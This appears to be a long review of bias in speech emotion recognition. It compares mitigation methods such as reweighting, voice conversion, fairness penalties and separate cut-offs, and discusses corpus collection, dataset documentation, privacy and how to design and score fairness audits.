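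The detector identifies gender correctly 94.4% of the time, but its mistakes matter more when one gender has far fewer recordings. If an emotion had 1,000 recordings by men and 50 by women, and the detector were wrong 5.6% of the time for both, it would label 56 of the men's recordings and 47 of the women's as female. More than half of the recordings given extra weight as women's would then be men's. The guessed labels still helped, perhaps because the detector's mistakes involve only a few actors.

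PG-DRO, a method that uses the detector's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no guesses, widened the gap to 0.318.

Voice clusters could in principle help with any characteristic that affects the voice. Across the four methods, they reduced the true-positive-rate gap by an average of 17% for race and 13% for age. These figures are fragile. In the study's preprint, Lin and colleagues list 76 to 82 recordings by Asian speakers in three of the five test parts. Each CREMA-D actor contributed about 82 recordings, so the result for Asian speakers in each of those parts must depend on one person.

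### Giving one speaker's emotion another speaker's voice

Weights can only emphasize existing recordings, but *CO-VADA* creates new ones with voice conversion software, which makes a recording sound as if someone else had spoken it. For example, the software can turn a woman's happy recording into an equally happy one in a man's voice.

The method needs no gender labels. It trains an ordinary model and stops early, when the model is likely to rely on the easiest patterns. Within each emotion, it ranks the recordings by the model's error and splits them into an easy half and a hard half. It then pairs easy recordings with hard ones at random and converts each easy recording to the voice in its paired hard recording. The converted recording keeps its original emotion label. Finally, the method trains a new model on both the original and converted recordings.

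On the skewed CREMA-D, *CO-VADA* reduced the true-positive-rate gap from 0.278 to 0.233, while macro-F1 stayed at 0.65. This was about as good as reweighting by voice clusters and clearly worse than reweighting by true gender labels. *CO-VADA* had the smallest gap of the methods tested on MSP-Podcast, but reweighting by voice clusters did better on MSP-IMPROV.

The gain may be modest because there are so few happy recordings by men to convert. One CREMA-D training set has 102 happy recordings by women and five by men. Even if all five fall in the hard half, they make up only about 9% of it, so around ten of the 107 converted recordings would have a man's voice. The ratio of women's to men's voices would improve from about 20:1 to 13:1. Recordings with happiness as a second emotion could change these numbers somewhat. The gap for happiness, which had been the largest, fell only from 0.379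 to 0.374.

Choosing which recordings to convert also seems to matter little, with most of the benefit coming from the conversion itself. Converting random pairs reduced the gap to 0.240, which is within the range of 0.227 to 0.247 produced by changing minor settings of the full method.

A converted recording may sound like a man and still express happiness the way the original woman did. If men and women express it differently, the model learns an unrealistic combination. Conversion can also alter rhythm and speaking rate, which carry emotion. In their survey, Lin and colleagues also warn that people who agreed to be in a corpus may not have consented to this use of their voices.

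### Penalizing the largest gap in any language

Research on text suggests that telling a speech language model in its prompt to ignore the speaker's gender won't be enough to remove its bias. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) found that meaningful reductions in bias required further training, not just a different prompt.

*ERM-MinMaxGAP* changes the objective while training Qwen2-Audio on the dubbed *Friends* recordings described earlier. In each language, it takes the difference between the model's average error on women's and men's lines. It penalizes only the largest of these:

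objective = average error + λ × (largest gap in any language)²

This prevents small gaps in English and German from hiding a large one in Japanese. But the penalty shrinks whether the higher error falls or the lower one rises. Suppose the error in Japanese is 1.3 for women and 1.1 for men. With λ = 10, the penalty is 10 × 0.2² = 0.40. Raising men's error to 1.3 would remove the penalty and add at most 0.10 to the average error, so training with a strong penalty can favor a less accurate model.

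That seems to have happened when the researchers fixed λ at 10. With audio alone, the average gender gap fell from 5.0 to 2.5 percentage points, but weighted F1 fell from 47.5% to 29.7%. The model had scored 34.9% before any training. To avoid this, *ERM-MinMaxGAP* starts λ at zero and adjusts it during training:

new λ = old λ + 0.5 × (gap on development data − 0.02)

The table compares this with ordinary training on the same recordings. As before, the average gap combines four measures.

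| Input | Training | Accuracy | True-positive-rate gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | Ordinary | 46.1% | 11.3 | 5.0 |
| Audio only | ERM-MinMaxGAP | 54.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Audio and transcript | Ordinary | 54.8% | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Audio and transcript | ERM-MinMaxGAP | 58.7% | 7.1 | 3.5 |

The true-positive-rate gap narrowed with both kinds of input. With audio alone, however, the gaps on the other three measures widened, and with transcripts, the average gap rose slightly. The paper's abstract says the average gap fell by 0.1 and 1.4 points. Those figures match a comparison with GPT-4o mini audio, which wasn't trained on these recordings, so they don't measure the penalty's effect.

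An eight-point accuracy gain from a fairness penalty is also surprising. The reported result comes from a single random seed, so some of the gain could be luck. The method looks promising for narrowing the true-positive-rate gap, but it needs repeated runs with different seeds.

### Separating the voice from the expression

ORCA, short for Orthogonal Residual Contrastive Adapter, aims to keep information about the speaker while stopping it from interfering with emotion. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, add a small network to a frozen encoder and train it on three tasks at once. One brings together recordings of the same words, one recordings of the same type of voice, and one recordings in the same expressive style. A penalty discourages the tasks from using overlapping directions in the encoder's output:

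objective = sum of the three task errors + λ × overlap between their directions

If the separation works, changing the speaker should hardly affect the part of the output that represents expression. Each training batch also includes equal numbers of recordings from 24 types of voice, which differ in gender, age and accent.

Adding ORCA to WavLM reduced the gap in average recall between women and men on CREMA-D from 4.4 to 1.8 percentage points. On MSP-Podcast, the gap in how closely valence scores matched human ratings fell from 0.07 to 0.03. These corpora had no added skew, so the results are more relevant to ordinary use.

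The 4.4-point gap can't be compared with the 28-point gap in the skewed experiments, because differences in average recall can cancel out across emotions. The 4.4-point gap is also close to what chance could produce. If recall varies between actors with a standard deviation of ten points, the difference in average recall between CREMA-D's 48 men and 43 women has a standard error of about two points.

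ORCA also uses extra training data, which may explain some of its improvement. Shamsaie and Modarressi trained it on synthetic speech from an audit they published with it, plus balanced samples from existing corpora, including CREMA-D and MSP-Podcast. In a test of how well the encoder represented words across accents, ORCA reduced the gap from 0.041 to 0.019, but only to 0.029 without balanced batches. Balancing therefore accounted for nearly half of the reduction in this test, even though the method was designed around separation.

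### Setting different cut-offs

Developers can also leave a model unchanged and adjust the probability at which it reports an emotion. In the earlier example of happy recordings, the same acoustic evidence gave a probability of 73% for a woman and 31% for a man. With cut-offs of 73% for women and 31% for men, the model would need the same evidence to report happiness in either.

Lin and colleagues cite work on software that verifies a speaker's identity, in which separate cut-offs reduced wrongful rejections for groups that a single cut-off had penalized. An emotion recognition product would have to know or guess each user's gender to do the same. It would also openly apply different rules to women and men, and some users would object even if the results were fairer.

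### Would these methods help with ordinary data?

Ordinary podcasts are far less skewed than these training sets, so reweighting has less to correct. If an emotion has equal numbers of recordings by women and men, every recording gets a weight of 2, which has the same effect as no weighting. Reweighting therefore cannot reduce the true-positive-rate gap of 0.08 that remained on MSP-Podcast with balanced data.

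*Is It Still Fair?* tested reweighting on podcasts without added skew. Reweighting narrowed the gaps but left large ones in Mandarin, so a correction made on one corpus may not be enough on another.

There is even less evidence on other groups. The results for race and age come from CREMA-D's 91 actors, and none of these experiments tested whether a method improves emotion recognition for children, people with speech disorders or speakers with different accents.

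### Does one group rise or the other fall?

A gap can close because a model improves for the worse-served group or because it deteriorates for the better-served one. Most of these studies publish only the size of the gap, so readers can't tell which happened.

The *EMO-Debias* figures allow a rough estimate. On MSP-Podcast with WavLM, reweighting lowered macro-F1 from 0.43 to 0.37 and the F1 gap from 0.13 to 0.09. The test set has similar numbers of recordings by women and men, so F1 for a typical emotion would have changed as follows:

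better-served gender: 0.43 + 0.065 ≈ 0.50 before, 0.37 + 0.045 ≈ 0.42 after

worse-served gender: 0.43 − 0.065 ≈ 0.37 before, 0.37 − 0.045 ≈ 0.33 after

By this estimate, the model got worse for both genders. On CREMA-D, the same calculation gives a drop from 0.71 to 0.70 for the better-served gender and a rise from 0.59 to 0.60 for the other.

*Is It Still Fair?* does publish separate scores. Adding fairness weights to its best ordinary adaptation method changed average recall in different ways for different emotions:

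| Emotion and language | Men before | Men after | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, English | 60% | 74% | 65% | 64% |
| Happiness, English | 64% | 74% | 69% | 76% |
| Anger, English | 65% | 70% | 68% | 60% |
| Anger, Mandarin | 58% | 48% | 72% | 64% |

The equalized-odds gap narrowed in all four cases, but that score alone doesn't show whether recognition improved or worsened. For happiness in English, both women and men benefited. For anger in Mandarin, recall fell by 8 to 10 points for both, and the model became no better than guessing for men.

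The same danger exists in a related task, detecting depression from the voice. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested downsampling on two models for this task in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*. In one model, F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.59 for men and fell from 0.64 to 0.60 for women, while in the other it fell for both.

Hu and colleagues had better results with a method that estimates how much gender alone affects the prediction and subtracts that effect. In the second model, F1 rose by about 0.03 for both men and women. However, the test had only 47 people, and only seven women and seven men had depression, so one person could noticeably change the result. The correction also overshot in the first model, which had predicted depression 2.6 times as often for women as for men and afterwards predicted it 0.7 times as often.

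Whether it is acceptable to lower accuracy for one group depends on how the system is used. If a call centre uses the scores to decide who waits, a less accurate system that performs equally well across groups might treat callers more fairly. But if a clinic uses them to detect distress, missing more distressed women does not help the men.

### Groups with no recordings

Reweighting divides each recording's weight by the number of recordings from its group. If a corpus has no angry recordings by people over 70, there is nothing to weight. Downsampling every group to the size of the smallest would then delete every angry recording. Worst-group training and penalties on the gap between groups both need an error for each group, which can't be calculated without recordings. An emotion that is missing from the label set poses the same problem.

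Voice conversion could go a little further by using older voices from a corpus made for transcription, but the result would be an older person's voice expressing anger the way a young actor does. Lin and colleagues describe a similar limit with accents, because ordinary voice conversion changes the speaker's voice but keeps the accent of the original recording.

Personalization uses no group labels. Lin and colleagues describe a system by Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller that adapts emotion recognition to each new user with a few of their recordings. This could help someone whose illness has narrowed their range of pitch, because the model could compare a new recording with the person's usual voice. But neutral samples would show only how the person normally sounds, so the model would still need an example of fear from them or someone like them to learn how they sound when frightened.

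## What can new recordings and better documentation do?

New recordings are the most direct remedy when a corpus has few or no examples of a group or an emotion. Even a modest number can raise accuracy a lot, but many new corpora balance one characteristic, such as gender, and lack variety in others. Developers need documentation to find many of the gaps and to apply some of the training methods that narrow them, though documentation alone doesn't improve a model.

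The age experiment by Cahyawijaya and colleagues gives the best idea of how much new recordings can help. Adding older speakers to training data from younger adults cut the gap in F1 between the two age groups from 30 points to 8 in English and from 70 to 37 in Mandarin. A product used by people outside those corpora would probably gain less.

### Searching podcasts for rare emotions

Busso and colleagues used existing emotion models to find clips for MSP-Podcast that were likely to be emotional. They ranked women's and men's clips separately, noted why they chose each one, and adjusted the cut-offs to balance emotions and genders. A trained listener then removed unsuitable clips, including any with profanity, so the corpus probably lost some of its angriest speech.

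Such a search can underrepresent speech that its models recognize poorly. Suppose the podcasts contain 1,000 clips of fear, half of them loud and half quiet. If the models find 60% of the loud clips and 5% of the quiet ones, the corpus will have 300 loud clips and 25 quiet ones, so quiet fear will fall from 50% of the examples to 8%. A model trained on that corpus will be worse at recognizing quiet fear, and if the team uses it for the next search, the imbalance will grow. This could have happened with MSP-Podcast, because its team trained some of the search models on earlier versions of the corpus.

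Busso and colleagues used many different models to reduce this risk. They also labelled every suitable clip from 117 podcasts without searching for emotion, which provides a baseline for judging what the search achieved. The table compares each emotion's share of those clips with its share of the rest of the corpus.

| Emotion | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.6% | 45.8% |
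| Happiness | 22.1% | 18.9% |
| Anger | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| Sadness | 9.5% | 3.9% |
| Surprise | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Contempt | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Disgust | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Fear | 0.7% | 0.8% |

The search roughly quadrupled the share of anger and more than doubled that of sadness, but it barely changed the shares of the four rarest emotions. The comparison is rough, since 117 podcasts may not be typical and contain only 116 clips of fear. Still, fear seems to be about as rare in the searched podcasts as in the others.

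One possible reason is that the search models had few natural examples of fear to learn from. *Curriculum Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition from Crowdsourced Labels* (2018) used an early version of MSP-Podcast with so little fear that the researchers dropped the category, and a classifier trained without that category can't be used to find fearful speech.

Models also do worse on the unsearched clips. With WavLM, Busso and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 0.30 on their main test set and 0.21 on the unsearched one. This drop would be expected if the search favours expressions that models already recognize. But annotators also agreed less about the unsearched clips (a kappa of 0.29, compared with 0.41), so less reliable labels could explain part of the drop.

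Biased labels are a greater risk when no human listener checks them. *NaturalVoices* (2025), a dataset for voice conversion, uses the same podcasts as MSP-Podcast, about 5,000 hours in all. A classifier trained on IEMOCAP, MSP-IMPROV, MSP-Podcast and CREMA-D assigned its emotion categories. If that classifier labeled an older speaker's ordinary voice as sad, any emotion model trained on those labels will learn the mistake.

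### Recruiting a balanced set of speakers

Researchers who recruit speakers can decide in advance how many they need from each group. *UFTBESD* (2026), a Bangla corpus, contains 1,400 recordings of 50 men and 50 women aged 19 to 60, who each spoke two sentences in seven emotional states. SUBESCO, the earlier Bangla corpus, has five times as many recordings but only 20 speakers, none over 35.

The new corpus has 100 recordings of each emotion from each gender. If a model's true recall is 65%, the difference between its measured recall for women and for men on one emotion will have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The corpus could therefore reveal a gap of about 15 points, but not a gap of 5. It has no speakers over 60, and its two sentences cover very little of the language.

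A dataset can balance its emotions and still lack variety among its speakers. *VocalAffectBench* (2026) is a new English test set with 40 clips for each of seven emotions. Speakers recorded the same short script in three different emotions, so a model can't infer the emotion from the words. The researchers collected recordings from 68 people, but every clip in the public version has a General American accent. One reviewer also removed clips in which the emotion seemed wrong or unclear. A model could do well on this test and still misread Scottish or Nigerian speakers, or anyone whose anger that reviewer would have found unclear.

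Small teams can record children and teenagers if they arrange consent. *EmoTale* (2025), a corpus of acted Danish and English speech, recruited through flyers, social media and theatre schools. It was open to anyone aged seven or over who spoke Danish, and guardians gave written consent for participants under 18. However, it sought people with acting experience, which most of the public lacks.

Some large datasets contain no newly recorded speakers. *AffectSpeech*, with more than 250,000 recordings, combines eight emotional corpora, including RAVDESS and CREMA-D, with parts of two general speech collections. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga warn that combining datasets can worsen existing inequalities when the same groups are missing from all of them. Combining them can also invalidate a cross-corpus test. If a model was trained on AffectSpeech, its training data included RAVDESS actors, so a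 good score on RAVDESS wouldn't show that it works for new speakers.

### Corpora for under-represented communities

Researchers can sometimes fill a gap by labelling recordings that already exist. In *Akan Cinematic Emotions (ACE)* (2025), Sasu, Wu and colleagues took 6,162 utterances from 21 films in Akan, which about 20 million people speak, mainly in Ghana. With 155 male and 153 female speakers, the dataset is far more varied than most acted corpora, though film acting may exaggerate emotion. ACE is the first dataset of emotional dialogue in an African language to combine sound, video and text.

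*DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026), the first corpus of its kind, adds emotion labels to 1,492 utterances from 108 speakers in an existing collection on Alzheimer's disease. Loudness differed between emotions, which suggests that people with the disease keep some of the usual links between feeling and voice. The annotators' agreement was low even after they had practised together (kappa 0.23 to 0.31). Relatives and carers might hear these emotions more accurately, which could be tested by comparing their labels with those of strangers.

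Making new recordings with a community takes preparation. *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026) describes a project to collect ordinary speech in a language of southern Peru. The researchers first partnered with a local university and a community group and asked what people needed. They then agreed on a licence, prepared questions about farming, health care and technology, and translated the recording website. Volunteers read aloud, spoke spontaneously and checked each other's recordings. The project collected about 35 hours of spontaneous speech, but volunteers had validated only about five of them when the data was released.

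Collecting new recordings can depend as much on trust as on equipment. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), which collected about 3,000 hours of speech from 4,777 people in five Kenyan languages, relied on local organizers to overcome distrust. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026) found that most of the datasets it audited had used crowdsourcing, while the two made specifically for queer speakers recruited by word of mouth and social media within the community. One of those two, PTMV, is free to download, but its makers intend it for clinical uses such as voice coaching for transmasculine people. Training a commercial emotion model on it would go beyond that purpose.

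*Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026) argues that communities should take part from the design stage, because collecting more data doesn't ensure that the data serves them. For an emotion corpus, this could mean letting speakers help choose the label set and the annotators. A community may also want a say in how the corpus is used later. *Swivuriso* (2025) reports that the licence for one South African speech dataset emphasizes community ownership and ethical commercial use.

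Published costs for emotion corpora are scarce, but *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a speech translation dataset, gives some idea. More than 250 Nigerian speakers each received $15 for recording about 250 sentences, or six cents a sentence. At that rate, 62,500 recordings cost roughly $3,750. An emotion corpus of the same size would also need listeners to judge the emotion in each recording. If each judgement also cost six cents, five per recording would cost $18,750, five times as much as the recordings.

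### Synthetic emotional speech

A speech generator can produce any amount of speech in any emotion, so researchers don't need to record frightened people. *EmoVoice* (2025) introduces a dataset of more than 20,000 English clips, about 40 hours, generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio model. It solves the shortage of rare emotions by including similar numbers of clips for each of seven emotions, including fear and disgust. But it makes the shortage of speakers worse, because it has only five voices, with about 4,000 clips per voice, compared with 82 per actor in CREMA-D.

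Human listeners still need to confirm that the intended emotion is audible in synthetic speech. Schuhmann and colleagues had two experts judge each of the 12,600 clips in EmoNet-Voice. The clips they sent to further experts were mainly those in which both had heard the emotion, so 4,538 clips have only two judgments.

The measured benefits are mixed. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) used a system that copies the emotional style of one recording onto another. The researchers generated 5,000 converted clips for each emotion and kept the 100 that best matched the target. Adding these to IEMOCAP's training data improved the result for four emotions by a relative 3.7%, which would raise a score of 0.70 to about 0.73. With only 100 original recordings per emotion, the improvement was 5.7%. These are overall gains, so they don't show whether any gap between groups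 narrowed.

*Semantics-Aware Generative Latent Data Augmentation for Learning in Low-Resource Domains* tested a harder case, in which the model had emotional speech from other languages but only neutral speech from the target language. Synthetic audio didn't help, and results fell sharply as the researchers added more of it. Generating the encoder's output vectors instead of audio worked better. With 200 artificial examples per emotion, performance rose by 18 percentage points on fear and 14 on surprise. The researchers think the audio failed because speech generators don't preserve emotion well enough.

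Artificial vectors are lists of numbers, so a native speaker can't listen to them and reject any that sound wrong, as they could with synthetic clips. Both approaches also depend on patterns learned from existing speech, so a generator trained on recordings of very few frightened 80-year-olds has little basis for imitating one. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) notes that synthetic speech often differs from spontaneous speech in melody, rhythm and how neighbouring sounds blend.

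### Datasheets and data statements

*Right the docs* (Reid and Williams, 2023) traces the main proposals for documenting datasets. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for written language in 2018. These describe who produced the language, who annotated it, and the situation it comes from. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for any kind of data. In a datasheet, dataset makers answer questions about the data's purpose, how they collected and labelled it, known errors, and uses to avoid.

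*Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) adds speech-specific questions to dataset documentation, following a review of 220 speech datasets and 178 studies. Several apply directly to the gaps in emotion corpora. Dataset makers should report hours and speaker numbers for combinations of characteristics, such as older women, as well as for each characteristic separately. They should state how much of the speech they collected was left out, and why. They should also define the groups they name and say whether speakers agreed to the release of their personal details.

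The question on emotion covers feelings that change a speaker's pitch or tone, mainly because these can disrupt other speech software. Documentation for an emotion corpus needs more detail, including how the emotion arose, which labels annotators could choose, and who the annotators were. The table gives a short version for MSP-Podcast 2.0, based on the description by Busso and colleagues.

| Field | Recorded | Left empty |
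|---|---|---|
| Speakers by combined characteristics | 3,641 identified speakers, with gender | Age, race, accent, health, and all combinations |
| Annotators | 13,205 crowd workers and 75 students, with age and gender | Race, first language, cultural background |
| How the emotion arose | Podcasts, talk shows and lectures, not produced for the corpus | What the speakers felt |
| Label set | Eight main emotions, a longer second list, "other", and three scales | Nothing |
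| Recordings dropped | Rules on length, number of words, noise, music, overlapping voices and profanity | How many clips each rule removed, and whose |
| Consent | A licence for all but 40 of 6,007 podcasts | Whether speakers agreed to emotion labelling |

MSP-Podcast is better documented than most corpora, and its team also releases every annotator's individual answers. Filling in a documentation form for it still turns up problems. The paper's text lists 2,043 women and 1,598 men, but its table reverses these numbers, so a reader can't tell whether the corpus has more female or male speakers.

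The annotator field also shows that 75 students, all from the University of Texas at Dallas, supplied 66% of the 1.4 million annotations, an average of about 12,700 each. The team sent them weekly reports on how well they agreed with one another and retrained those who fell below a threshold. This weeds out careless work, but it could also teach a student from a different background to stop reporting what they hear.

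### How well do dataset makers document speech?

Reid and Williams interviewed 13 people who work with voice data and checked the documentation of nine voice datasets. Eight gave speakers' gender, but only two gave accent and only one gave age or nationality. The people who most need this information often can't afford to commission a dataset and must choose among free ones. Interviewees also complained that every dataset uses its own format, which makes datasets hard to compare or combine.

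Larger reviews found the same weakness. *Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) examined 175 datasets of speech, music and other sounds used in recent research and found that documentation was often scant. It also counted 77 proprietary datasets, 61 of which were never released, often without a stated reason. Outsiders can't check an unreleased dataset's documentation against its recordings. Of 28 Arabic speech datasets in *Arab Voices* (2026), 16 gave speakers' gender and six gave their age.

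Missing records can prevent fairness tests. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues, 2026) audited 39 datasets for training software to detect faked voices. Only 19 gave speaker numbers with labels for both men and women, and characteristics such as accent, age, ethnicity and disability were largely absent. The paper concludes that fairness is largely impossible to assess with these datasets. Many of them also reuse the same few speech collections. At least four list the same 107 speakers, 46 men and 61 women, so even the 19 include fewer different people than their speaker counts add up to.

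These reviews cover speech datasets in general or datasets for other tasks. Emotion corpora seem to document gender more often. In *CAMEO* (2025), which combines 13 of them, 93% of recordings have a gender label. The share may be lower in other emotion corpora, because the selection for *CAMEO* favored those with information about speakers.

Software can check a dataset's documentation but can't replace it. Jayawardena, Haddela and colleagues (2026), in *EuqAud*, propose a score from −10 to 10 for gender imbalance in an audio dataset, based on the number of recordings, the amount of speech, and variation in pitch and loudness. The score needs a gender label for each clip. It also ignores emotion labels, so it can't show whether most of the angry clips are by men. Jayawardena and colleagues describe another tool, Nkululeko, that estimates speakers' gender and age and tests whether they are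 linked to a dataset's labels. This is closer to what an emotion corpus needs, but the results depend on how accurate those estimates are.

### Privacy and categories

The strongest argument against collecting more personal details is that they can expose the speakers. CREMA-D has 91 actors, an average of two or three for each combination of age, sex, race and ethnicity. If the corpus also listed illnesses, many actors would be the only person in their category, and anyone who knew a colleague had taken part could look up their illnesses. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues warn that health records could do serious harm if researchers store them badly or release them without consent.

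Corpus makers can lower this risk by asking for separate permission to publish personal details, using broad age bands, and releasing totals instead of individual records. But totals for combinations of characteristics can still identify people in very small groups, which are often the ones that most need testing. A safer option is to keep the records private and let others submit predictions for scoring. Busso and colleagues already do this with one test set, withholding its labels and speaker information. The same arrangement could produce separate scores for each age group or health condition without revealing who belongs to it.

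Leaving a detail out of a dataset doesn't always keep it private. *Can we reconstruct a dysarthric voice with the large speech model* (2025) used recordings from a collection of disordered speech that doesn't list speakers' gender, so the researchers guessed it with software, and the speakers lost control over how others describe them.

Another objection is that categories differ between countries. An American list of races would make little sense in Ghana or Denmark. Even gender categories vary. The audit of queer inclusion lists one large American dataset with five gender options and another with two. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues point out that requiring balance across a fixed list could also discourage work on neglected languages, because such data is already slow and expensive to collect.

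Corpus makers can still document their speakers without a worldwide list by letting people describe themselves, publishing the exact question and options, and defining each group. For speech, a person's first language and where they grew up may be more useful to record than race, since these affect the voice more directly.

### Can documentation change a model?

Reid and Williams agree that documentation alone doesn't reduce bias, because a developer has to respond to it by rebalancing the training data, collecting more, or retraining the model. They cite research in which datasheets led practitioners to think about a dataset's ethical problems, but this finding doesn't show that models make fewer errors. No study seems to have compared emotion models built with and without a datasheet.

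Recording each speaker's gender can make training methods that reduce bias considerably more effective. On the skewed version of CREMA-D, the methods that Lin, Chou and Lee tested narrowed the gender gap by an average of 42% with recorded gender labels, but only 29% with guessed ones. Collecting the recorded labels required only asking each actor a question when the corpus was made.

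## What should an audit test, and what does the law require?

An audit should test a speech emotion system on the kinds of people and recordings it will handle in use, and the auditor should decide how large a performance gap counts as failure before seeing any results. Published test suites do only part of this. The European Union bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions, and treats most other uses as high-risk. Its requirement for representative data doesn't apply to these high-risk uses until December 2027.

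### Planning the audit

An auditor should start by writing down what the software will be used for, because the use determines which errors matter. If a call centre wants to move frightened callers up the queue, the worst error is to miss a frightened caller, so the main measure is recall for fear. If the company planned to flag abusive callers instead, false alarms for anger would matter more.

An auditor should choose which groups to compare based on who calls, rather than on which details a corpus records. For a pension helpline, the groups might be older people, people with regional or foreign accents and people who have had a stroke. Combinations such as older women matter too, but each added comparison increases the chance of a false alarm. Six groups and eight emotions make 48 comparisons, and about two would look statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The auditor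 should therefore name a few main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as leads to follow up.

The next step is to work out how many recordings each group needs:

n = 7.84 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected recall and d is the smallest gap worth finding. The constant 7.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If the expected recall is 65%, the audit needs about 360 recordings of fear from each group to detect a gap of 10 percentage points, and about 1,430 to detect a gap of 5 points.

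Those figures hold only if every recording comes from a different person. With m recordings per speaker, the auditor must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where r measures how alike one speaker's results are. If m is 10 and r is 0.1, the total rises to about 680 recordings from 68 speakers in each group. Six groups would need about 400 speakers, far more than the 91 actors in CREMA-D. Few people will supply ten recordings of real fear anyway, so it is better to recruit more speakers and record each of them less.

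### Choosing the test recordings

The test recordings should come from a corpus that the developer didn't train on. Keeping test speakers out of the training set is necessary but not always enough. *Beyond Accuracy* describes two subtler ways that test data can leak. Some researchers make altered copies of their recordings, such as higher-pitched versions, before splitting them into training and test sets, so a copy of a test recording can end up in the training set. Others adjust each voice using statistics from the test speakers' recordings. One published system scored 84.3% on RAVDESS with that adjustment and 75.7% without it.

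The test recordings should also resemble the audio the model will process in use. In their survey of speech software, Lin and colleagues cite evidence that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's, so a model that is fair on studio recordings may not be fair on the phone. Background noise needs testing too, and *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* did this by mixing podcast clips with city sounds at the same volume as the speech.

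Real callers also talk about different things, which makes groups harder to compare. *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (2026) uses a regression to adjust for the meaning of what each person said. It compared women and men on transcription and on the quality of models' answers, but the same approach could work for emotion labels.

### Deciding what counts as failure

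The audit report should give recall and false alarms for each emotion and group, with the number of speakers and an uncertainty range. The auditor should decide beforehand what counts as a pass. For example, if the audit finds a gap of 6 points, with a 95% range from −2 to 14, and the company has said it will tolerate no more than 10, the system passes under a rule that uses only the estimate but fails under one that requires the whole range to be within the limit.

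One possible rule fails a system only if the range excludes zero. This system would pass, as would almost any system in a small enough audit, because small samples produce wide ranges. A stricter rule passes a system only if the whole range lies within the limit. Under that rule this system would fail, which would give its developer a reason to pay for a larger test. The stricter rule makes more sense when an error could deprive someone of a job or medical help. Either rule also needs a minimum accuracy for every group, since a model that guesses at random has no real gap between groups.

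### Published test suites

The most detailed public test suite comes mainly from audEERING, a German voice analysis company. In *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues (2023) defined 2,029 pass-or-fail tests and applied them to 11 models trained on MSP-Podcast. The models scored arousal, valence and dominance, or chose among anger, happiness, neutral and sadness. The table shows the main fairness limits for these four categories.

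| Test | What it compares | Largest difference allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Recall for each emotion, women and men | 17.5 points |
| Pitch | Recall for each emotion, speakers with low, medium and high voices | 22.5 points |
| Accent | How often the model outputs each emotion, 31 accents reading one English paragraph | 22.5 points |
| Language | How often the model outputs each emotion, six languages | 10 points |
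| Wording | Effect of positive or negative words on the output, eight languages | 7.5 points |

Derington and colleagues set the limits by simulating unbiased random models 1,000 times for each set of conditions. They used the largest chance difference as a guide, so a model that exceeds the limit is probably biased. But the limits are based on what the test can detect rather than on how much harm a gap would do.

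The tests can also miss large gaps between groups, because they compare each group with all speakers combined. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of women's angry recordings and 46% of men's. With equal numbers of recordings from women and men, the combined figure is 63%. Each group differs from it by 17 points, so the model passes the recall test despite a 34-point gap between women and men.

The next table gives the share of tests passed by five of the models, averaged over the three scales and the categories.

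| Model | Correctness | Fairness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, large | 70% | 94% | 65% |
| wav2vec 2.0, large, trained on varied speech | 69% | 93% | 69% |
| WavLM | 64% | 93% | 67% |
| axlstm, trained on general audio | 54% | 98% | 26% |
| CNN14, no earlier training | 50% | 95% | 31% |

All 11 models passed more than 90% of the fairness tests, and one of the least accurate models had the highest pass rate. Derington and colleagues warn that failing suggests a model is unfair, but passing doesn't prove it is fair. The tests also don't cover age, race or health.

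The individual results are more useful than the pass rates. When the researchers added a cough to each recording, the large HuBERT model changed 37% of its "neutral" labels to "happiness", perhaps because it confused coughing with laughter. The software could therefore label a caller with lung disease as happy. The models that scored valence best also relied partly on words. When a synthetic voice spoke English in a neutral tone, negative words lowered WavLM's valence score by 0.12 and positive words raised it by 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1. Relying on words is unlikely to work as well in a language the model wasn't trained on.

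A second suite, *TrustSER* (2023), measures fairness with equalized odds and adds tests of privacy, energy use and resistance to deliberate attacks.

### TRIAD, an audit with synthetic voices

TRIAD, which Shamsaie and Modarressi published in September 2026 along with the ORCA training method described earlier, avoids differences in wording and recording conditions by generating every recording. They wrote 120 emotionally neutral sentences and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash speech generator speak each one in 24 voices and ten styles:

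120 sentences × 24 voices × 10 styles = 28,800 recordings

The voices combine two genders, three age bands and four accents (General American, Indian, Spanish and Mandarin). The styles are neutral, cheerful, sad, angry, fearful, calm, excited, bored, whispered and projected. Every voice speaks every sentence in every style, so a difference between groups cannot come from the wording or the mix of emotions.

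Software transcribed the recordings, and the researchers regenerated the 3.1% in which too many words were wrong. People then checked 8% of the recordings. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.76 for style and 0.81 for gender, age and accent.

Shamsaie and Modarressi used four of the styles to test two closed models, whose developers don't release them for inspection. They gave each model 11,520 recordings. One task was to recognize the style, and a separate task was to answer a question about the sentence's content.

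| | OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 | Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| Style recognized, female voices | 71.4% | 73.0% |
| Style recognized, male voices | 65.2% | 67.9% |
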